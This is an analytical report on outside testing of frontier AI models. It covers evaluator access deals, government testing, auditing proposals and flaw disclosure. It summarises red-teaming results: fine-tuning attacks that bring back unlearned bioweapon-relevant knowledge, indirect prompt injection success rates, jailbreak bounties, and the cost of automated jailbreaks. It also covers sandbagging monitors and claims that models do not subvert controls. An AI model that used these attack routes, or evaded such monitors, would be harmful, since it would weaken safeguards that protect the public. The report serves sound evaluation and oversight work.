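| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, and researchers | A handful of models, at least one internal-only; raw written reasoning; selected tests and many transcripts | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
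| Redaction | Anthropic may require it, in set categories | OpenAI may ask for it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for it, for any non-public information | OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| Delay | As long as Anthropic's redaction review takes | OpenAI may ask for one | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for a delay | OpenAI may ask for one |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One public report, with nothing about internal-only models | METR publishes independently |

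Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give the public much of a check on OpenAI.

Neither company's scheme deals much with jailbreaks so far. OpenAI says that its first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They could reveal that a model deceives its developer, but they are not designed to test whether a user can persuade ChatGPT to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's separate arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more relevant to jailbreaks, because *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards in the planned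 work.

Under an unusual rule in its contract, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes conversations, the most candid source inside the company, of little use to the public unless a document backs them up. OpenAI still has some reason not to refuse too often, because a report with several refused attestations would make readers suspicious.

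Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. Transluce has a similar arrangement and will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which oversees OpenAI but is still part of its structure, will also receive the full report without redactions.

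Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. On this evidence, Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised in September, though he welcomes the pilots and thinks all four organisations are good choices. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow up in early 2027 with a broader assessment and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

### Government testers

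Governments have mostly obtained early access by asking for it, as nonprofits do. OpenAI named both AISI and the American institute now called CAISI among its testers for o3. AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so official testers do not seem to get much extra time. Government testers may know about classified threats, which helps them choose what to test for. But governments draw on the same small pool of specialists as companies do. METR works with AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office, and belongs to a consortium that the US standards agency set up.

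The United States went further in June 2026, when an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

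The order allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is roughly the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. But a company that hands over its model three days before launch is also within that limit. The order's time limit also doesn't determine what officials may see, and they could learn less from a month with the public version of a model than from a week with a helpful-only version. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework works, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good or find out what happens to a model that does badly.

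Nonprofits' contracts usually let them tell the public something about their methods and conclusions, but give them no power over a release. The US government has shown that it can stop a release, but it tells the public very little about its reasons.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice places duties on the companies that have signed it. The Code does not define "appropriate" access, but the standard covers the model, information about it and time to test it, and a company may be able to meet the standard just by following "best practice", according to Charnock and colleagues.

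The Code leaves most of the practical questions open, including whether an evaluator must have a helpful-only model, whether a week is enough, and when black-box access stops being sufficient. "Best practice" is a particularly weak standard if it means whatever leading companies currently do, because companies can lower it together. If every large developer gave evaluators five days, each could cite the others as evidence that five days was best practice.

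Charnock and colleagues suggest tying the level of access to how much a model has changed. Black-box access might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, grey-box access a significant jump in ability, and white-box access a step change or a case where the release decision depends on the result. The rule is sensible, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation has measured it. If the developer decides, it has a reason to call its new model a minor update. A regulator could avoid this by starting from the higher level of access and letting the developer argue for less.

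Vague wording is useful for testing methods because they change quickly, and a law that listed the required tools in 2025 would already be out of date. The number of working days does not depend on technology in the same way, so the Code could set a minimum with little risk of having to revise it later.

### When the developer picks its evaluator

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their evaluators. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a clumsy evaluator may waste the available time or draw alarming conclusions from a broken test. A company will also show more to people it trusts to keep secrets. METR used codenames and confidentiality levels, and Anthropic probably would not have let METR's staff see internal data without them.

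The drawback is that evaluators want the company to invite them back. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access, because an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on better terms.

Gyges (2026) is more critical, answering the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with "No." Gyges complains that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

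METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from companies for its risk assessments, though they do give it free use of their models. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses conflicts it can't remove. The field is so small that almost anyone with the right skills will have friends or former colleagues at the big developers, so a strict ban on social ties could exclude most competent candidates.

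The complaint that access can be revoked is harder to answer. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its examiner, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access no matter what METR discloses about itself.

METR has shown some willingness to criticize a developer that gives it access. In May 2026 it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it deeper access than before, the opposite of what one would expect if the company punished criticism. But in both of its published disagreements with Anthropic, METR accepted the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator who reported, a week before a launch worth billions of dollars, that the model was too dangerous to release.

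In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. If so, even a perfectly independent auditor would have to rely on personal judgement, which readers could not check without seeing the evidence. This makes redactions more harmful than in accounting, where people roughly agree on how to count the money.

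Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims for evaluators to verify or falsify. Apollo's OpenAI pilot uses four such claims, including that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers' controls. The claims clarify what the evaluator is judging, but they are broad, and it will be difficult to prove that something never happened during months of internal use.

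### Proposals for independent auditing

The most modest proposal is a common set of terms, so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate alone. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic under evaluation. Like the Code, AEF-1 doesn't specify what kind of access each test needs. But it can save time in negotiations, and it gives evaluators a standard to cite when a developer offers less. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators' conditions. AEF-1 isn't binding, so a company that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on it.

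Brundage and colleagues want something closer to financial auditing. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and would check its claims against unpublished information. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how far others can rely on an audit's conclusion. The access levels AL1 to AL3 instead describe what an evaluator can see.

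At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

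By this measure, METR's position at Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2, because its staff can look around the company instead of waiting to be given documents. OpenAI's pilots are probably nearer AAL-1, since each covers one subject and OpenAI decides what to provide.

Several of the paper's recommendations address the problem of staying on good terms with the developer:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
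- Standard terms of engagement stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, wait out a cooling-off period.
- A nonprofit body whose standards need government approval oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The model is the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies.
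- Governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with stricter demands for uses like health and defence.

The last of these may strengthen evaluators' bargaining power the most. If a developer can't sell to hospitals or the armed forces without an audit, it needs an auditor about as much as the auditor needs access. The disclosure rules are easier to introduce but would change less, since METR already discloses a good deal and Anthropic can still revoke METR's access.

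Payment is harder to arrange. The paper calls for auditors to depend less on the companies they audit and for urgent work on alternatives. Donations support METR, a small group, but they would have to grow a great deal to support permanent teams inside every large developer. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. That would pay for many evaluators, but it also ties an evaluator to a joint investment with the company it evaluates, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support it.

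Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, among them METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. They also know better than most what developers have refused to show auditors. The paper proposes that auditors give unredacted reports to boards and in some cases to regulators. If a regulator had been entitled to METR's unredacted report in the British case, it could have checked the evidence while Anthropic kept its commercial secrets from competitors.

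## Whether deeper access and more testers find more flaws

Embedded evaluators want to see more of the model, while independent researchers mostly want more people to have permission to attack the public product. Evidence for one request is not evidence for the other. A developer could grant either one alone, for example by giving six people full access to the model, or by giving 100,000 people a chat window and offering a prize for finding flaws.

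Researchers have run controlled experiments on depth of access, though mostly on small models. The evidence on the number of testers comes from large public tests, which found a great many flaws but had no smaller group attacking the same system for comparison.

### The case against black-box testing

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. When it was published, outside auditors of the leading closed models worked mainly with black-box access, as far as the public knew. A tester who sees only outputs can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but can't rule out other failures because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, a message 20 fragments long can take 10^100 forms. The tester has to guess which inputs matter, so finding no failures may reflect poor guesses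 as much as a strong model.

One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With black-box access, she can compare its answers to matched pairs of users, but if she finds no difference, she may have picked the wrong questions. With access to the activations, she can train a probe to predict a user's politics. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably has no record of the user's politics to act on, even in conversations she never tried. However, the probe could miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form.

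Deeper access also saves effort. With gradients, a tester can work out which small change to an input would bring the model closer to failing, while a black-box tester has to find this out by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models and later worked on the closed ones. Attackers can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access to a closed model even if its developer denies that access to honest testers.

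A black-box tester also can't tell which layer of the safeguards stopped an attack. The model may have refused the request, or it may have complied and only a filter blocked the answer, in which case a single hole in the filter would leave the product unprotected. When AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI let it check this by switching off selected protections and attacking the rest separately. OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI shared that reasoning to help AISI find weaknesses more efficiently, which is plausible, since a tester who can read why a monitor flagged an attack has a better idea of what to try next. Measuring the benefit would require a second team to attack the same safeguards without the extra access.

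Some problems are easier to find by looking outside the model. Researchers found child abuse images in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets, which they couldn't have done with any reasonable amount of prompting. Casper and colleagues call access to data, code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box" access, and they want auditors to have it too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that an auditor needs, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A white-box test may reveal a tendency in the model that never appears in the finished product, with its filters and instructions. The two papers are compatible, because an auditor with access to only the model's internals or only the chat window would have a serious gap in her evidence.

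Developers worry that their models will leak if outsiders get deep access. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights need not leave the developer's servers. Auditors could run white-box tools through a special interface, or write their tests on a mock version of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. They could also work in a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make the interface for white-box tools flexible enough for auditors and still secure.

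### Testing models by altering them

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how much deeper access adds to an evaluation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They used eight methods to train copies of it to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon, a process known as unlearning. They kept eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

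They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, as a customer might. The other six altered the model itself, either by disturbing its activations or changing its weights, for example through fine-tuning. They used a multiple-choice test to measure how much biology each model could recall, where guessing would score about 25%.

These are the results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods:

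| Model | Score before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack that alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting was the most successful method overall because it seemed to remove the model's knowledge of biology while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. An auditor limited to input attacks would have seen a score of 28% and concluded that the knowledge was gone. Altering the model brought the score back up to 66%, so most of the knowledge was still there. TAR resisted alteration much better, but its models wrote too badly to be useful.

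On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. As a harder test, AISI staff on the project then attacked the models with the institute's unpublished input methods, which the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat these methods on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompting might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

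The team also tried to predict how badly each model would do against the worst input attack. Predictions based on four other input attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results. The correlation rose to 0.83 when the four predictors could include attacks that alter the model. This was a modest gain, raising the share of variation explained from about 59% to 69%.

Attackers can alter open-weight models, so testing only the unaltered model misses an obvious threat. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3 include no tests of altered models.

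For a hosted model, altering the weights is more like a stress test. A model that withstands fine-tuning is probably hard to break with prompts too, but a failure is harder to interpret. Customers of a hosted version could use only input attacks, and the best of these recovered only two percentage points from the rerouting model. The 66% might mean that there is a jailbreak nobody has found yet, or that the danger would arise only if someone stole the weights. An auditor could reasonably ask for stronger filters, but she would have no specific flaw to report.

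The experiment also suggests that auditors can get much of the benefit without full white-box access. The strongest attacks used fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues place at their middle level, AL2. A developer can let an auditor fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without revealing the weights.

All 65 models were derived from one small model, and the researchers say that other models may behave differently. They repeated the experiment with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning again did better than input attacks. Nine models were too few, however, to show whether the results of one kind of attack reliably predict the results of the other. *TamperBench* (2026) makes further comparisons easier by collecting attacks, defences and measurements in one toolkit. Outsiders have had little chance to repeat the full comparison on a closed frontier model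 because they lack white-box access.

Some evidence suggests that the advantage of deeper access shrinks with larger models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two ways to detect sandbagging. Black-box monitors read a model's answers and written reasoning, while probes read its internal activations. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a complicated task with tools, both became less accurate.

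### Anthropic's two public tests

The best-known evidence that more testers find more flaws comes from two tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that Claude generates from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in a private bounty, but somebody found one in a public demonstration.

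| | Bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days in February 2025 |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten forbidden questions | Eight questions about chemical weapons |
| Safeguards | A prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Apparently the updated version, with far fewer false refusals |
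| Prizes | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 and $20,000, announced on the third day; $55,000 paid in the end |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

Chance could explain why the larger group found a universal jailbreak and the smaller one didn't. The demonstration had 85% more participants, but they spent less time each, so total hours rose by less than a quarter. If the two systems were equally strong and testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the probability of finding none in 3,000 hours would be e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%.

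The tests also differed in their filters, questions and prizes. A filter that blocks fewer harmless requests may well let more harmful ones through. In the demonstration, an automatic grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which let them improve their attempts quickly. Any of these differences could have affected the results more than the extra 156 people.

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the demonstration, but four people did in the last two. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that the system held, as it reported after the bounty.

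Both tests also set a high bar for success. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty counted only a jailbreak that worked on every question, since one that worked on several would still show worrying gaps. The demonstration partly supports his point, since all 339 participants passed the first question but only four passed the last. That everyone counted passed the first question also suggests that Anthropic's count may leave out people who tried and passed none, in which case more than 339 people took part.

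Someone who finds a jailbreak in such a test would still face obstacles to causing harm. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no grader, and could check a set of instructions only by trying to follow them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. However, real attackers could keep trying for more than seven days.

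Anthropic has since used both crowdsourced testers and specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers working through HackerOne and teams from AISI, CAISI and the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested a successor system.

### Nearly 2,000 people against 22 models

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, organised a much larger contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. Participants tried to make AI agents that worked with simulated tools break their own rules in 44 situations. In one, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private.

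According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of task. The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack.

Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. This matters most to companies that build on a model, because they decide what their agents read.

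The contest's organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. For most models, ten attempts were enough to cause a violation in nearly every task. Attacks that beat the stronger models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. So attacks found by a crowd can help test a model that the crowd never saw, at least for a while.

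Many participants used variations of the same idea, so the 62,000 successes represent fewer than 62,000 separate flaws. One reusable attack worked on 58% of the tasks for one model. The figure of 4,700 isn't a count of separate flaws either, because the organisers took at most five attacks for each combination of model and task.

The contest also does not show that it needed 2,000 people. Since every model failed every task, a much smaller group might have reached the same headline result. The organisers could test this with their existing data by drawing random groups of 50, 200 or 1,000 participants and counting how many distinct flaws each group would have found. Ecologists use the same method to judge whether further sampling would turn up new species. If 200 people would have found 90% of the flaws, the other 1,800 added little. Agreeing on when two attacks exploit the same flaw would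 be the hard part, but even a rough count would measure the range of flaws better than the total number of successes does.

### How long experts need

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and it measures how long its own experts need to find one. For example, it compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert seeking help with biological misuse needed 10 minutes and an already public weakness for the first system, and more than seven hours and a new jailbreak for the second. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

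Luck probably doesn't explain a gap that large. If the two systems were equally hard to break and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute of work, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. But AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress, so it is not a random sample.

Other systems and subjects show much less progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team said that jailbreaking the latest models takes around 30 minutes for some developers' models and five hours for others. AISI also finds models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse, the area where developers have concentrated their efforts. More capable models are not noticeably harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a general test of ability with their resistance to attacks from the Gray Swan contest,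 ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

The 2026 figures are for cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that in the spring AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as cited by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks AISI reported and took measures against them, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

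It is hard to tell from this whether repeated expert testing makes safeguards harder to break. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours suggests that something worked, but AISI attributes it both to new layers of safeguards and to greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks, and nobody has separated the two effects. The GPT-5.6 results are closer to a direct test, because the same team tested the same model several times. Each round gave OpenAI specific attacks to block, and the next round still found more, as one would expect if a model has many flaws and each repair removes only a few.

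The time needed also depends on the testers, who improve with practice and build better tools. If safeguards and attackers improved at the same rate, the time would stay at about six hours even though both had progressed. The results would be more informative if AISI also attacked an old model with its current methods each time it tested a new one, so that readers could see how much faster the team had become.

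In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that the share of indirect prompt injections that succeed fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But comparisons between old and new models can exaggerate the improvement. The prompts in the system card's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models that OpenAI had told to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of these prompts, though, came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise particular attacks.

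Neither the hours a jailbreak takes nor the refusal rates measure harm. AISI warns that a model may comply with a forbidden request but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice could not use. Still, a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours should deter more people than one that takes ten minutes.

### People and automated testers

Much of a crowd's contribution is the number of attempts it makes, and software can now make many attempts cheaply. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models, which it tested with a toolkit that automatically combines known attacks. The toolkit sent several hundred thousand prompts. Anthropic's week-long demonstration involved roughly the same number of chats, more than 300,000.

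FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough for Grok 4.5, and $24 if the attacker wanted help only with cyberattacks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the higher of its two overall estimates at $278, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

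FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak more loosely than Anthropic does. Two participants in Anthropic's demonstration got answers to seven of the eight questions. If either used the same jailbreak throughout, FAR.AI would probably have called it universal, whereas Anthropic recorded a failure. Comparisons of such results therefore need to account for the definition each one uses.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows why a good automated score is only limited evidence of security. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak, yet AISI's experts had found one in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI's repairs in between may explain some of the difference. But FAR.AI tested known kinds of attack, deliberately held some back, and says a skilled attacker could probably do better. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI therefore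 presents its test as a minimum standard. A failure is strong evidence that a model is easy to break, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is secure.

Automated tools can also find new attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced a method that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers in OpenAI's tests. Human and automated testing are also becoming harder to separate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's red team responding to a model's refusal with a program that sent it thousands of prompts. An "hour of expert time" may therefore include more attempts than a member of the public could type in a month. Gray Swan, which organised the 2025 contest, now also develops automated red-teaming tools, and OpenAI worked with it to test Astra.

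All this weakens the case for inviting thousands of people just to make more attempts, but it matters less to the case for inviting people with unusual knowledge or different ideas about what counts as harm. A doctor may notice that a chatbot's advice is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, which a program built to find weapons recipes would never check. We can learn little from the large public tests about the value of including such people, because the organisers chose the forbidden questions and tasks in advance. A contest would also have to reward participants for reporting kinds of failure that were not on the list to reveal what the organisers had overlooked.

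## What happens after an outsider finds a flaw

More testers and deeper access lead to more reports, but a report helps only if its recipients respond sensibly. Software companies have had about three decades to learn how to handle reports from strangers. AI developers have borrowed much of their method, though it suits AI models less well. In June 2026, one outside finding led to a US government order that took Anthropic's best public model off the market for nearly three weeks.

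### Coordinated disclosure in software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. The finder writes to the program's maker, who reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and prepares a patch. Once the patch is out, or an agreed deadline has passed, the finder publishes the details. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all at once, so that the first company's patch doesn't reveal the flaw while the others' products are still vulnerable.

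A CVE number identifies each catalogued security flaw, so everyone can tell that they are discussing the same one, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates its severity. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outside disclosure greatly speeds up companies' patches. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a disclosure process.

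### Why AI models fit the process badly

Flaws are harder to reproduce in a model than in ordinary software. Anyone with the same version of a program can usually check for a reported bug, but a model may give a forbidden answer once and refuse the next time. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, and may dismiss the report as a mistake. Developers can also change a hosted model without customers noticing, in which case the finder can no longer show that the flaw existed.

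Many flaws carry over from one model to the next. Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, 0DIN, tried jailbreaks it already knew about on new Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. That is real progress, but some old jailbreaks still worked on the newest model on its first day. 0DIN deals in jailbreaks, so it has some interest in finding them, and its count doesn't separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

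The same flaw can also affect several companies' models, and no one reliably warns all of them. A researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models normally has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

There was also no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, so a developer and a government could reach opposite conclusions about the same one. Blocking a jailbreak often means blocking a type of request that honest people also make. Software patches mostly avoid this problem because they usually remove mistakes that no customer wanted.

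### A common reporting form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and many co-authors, makes three proposals. Researchers would file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than traditional security bugs, and would give researchers legal protection. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

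FLARE-AI, which Longpre and another group released in 2026, is an attempt to build some of that infrastructure. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found they had little in common. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how and where the reporter had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms.

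A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine what the form asks next. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and the reporter can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases. The system stores no copy by default, so it does not create a central collection of unfixed flaws that could be stolen.

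Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 49 people the team consulted, and several organisations have committed to receiving the reports. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Easy distribution also makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a report, sending it to ten developers rather than one raises the risk from 2% to about 18%. That is probably worth accepting if all ten have the flaw and can fix it, but not if the reporter just ticked every box.

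A better form also can't settle what should happen once a report arrives, which was the main dispute over Fable 5.

### Testing Fable 5 before release

When it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card suggests that most of this effort went into attacking the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had given similar safeguards and opened to the public competition. A smaller, private competition used Fable 5 itself.

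| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful request succeeded |
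| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about hacking; later, sometimes several steps of a malicious task |

The public competition averaged about 100 attempts an hour. At that rate, the 2,000 private submissions would have taken only about 20 hours, though attacks on Fable 5 may well have taken longer to prepare. Participants had no programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. The Opus 4.8 results are still relevant because Opus 4.8 had the same classifier and a closely related probe, but they are weaker evidence than the "over 1,000 hours" in the launch announcement suggests.

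AISI's experts got further than anyone else. The outside partner had used public techniques, which a developer can prepare for, while AISI developed its own attack. AISI could not reliably get Fable 5 to complete long hacking tasks, and was still working on this when the model went on sale. It warned against using these interim results to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and AISI's results are roughly consistent with that.

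### From a prompt to an export order

The first public claim came soon after the release, when a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator wrote that he had "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information anyone could look up. It said he had talked the model out of its refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Both accounts could be accurate, since Pliny seems to have counted any forbidden answer, while Anthropic counted only answers that would help someone do serious harm.

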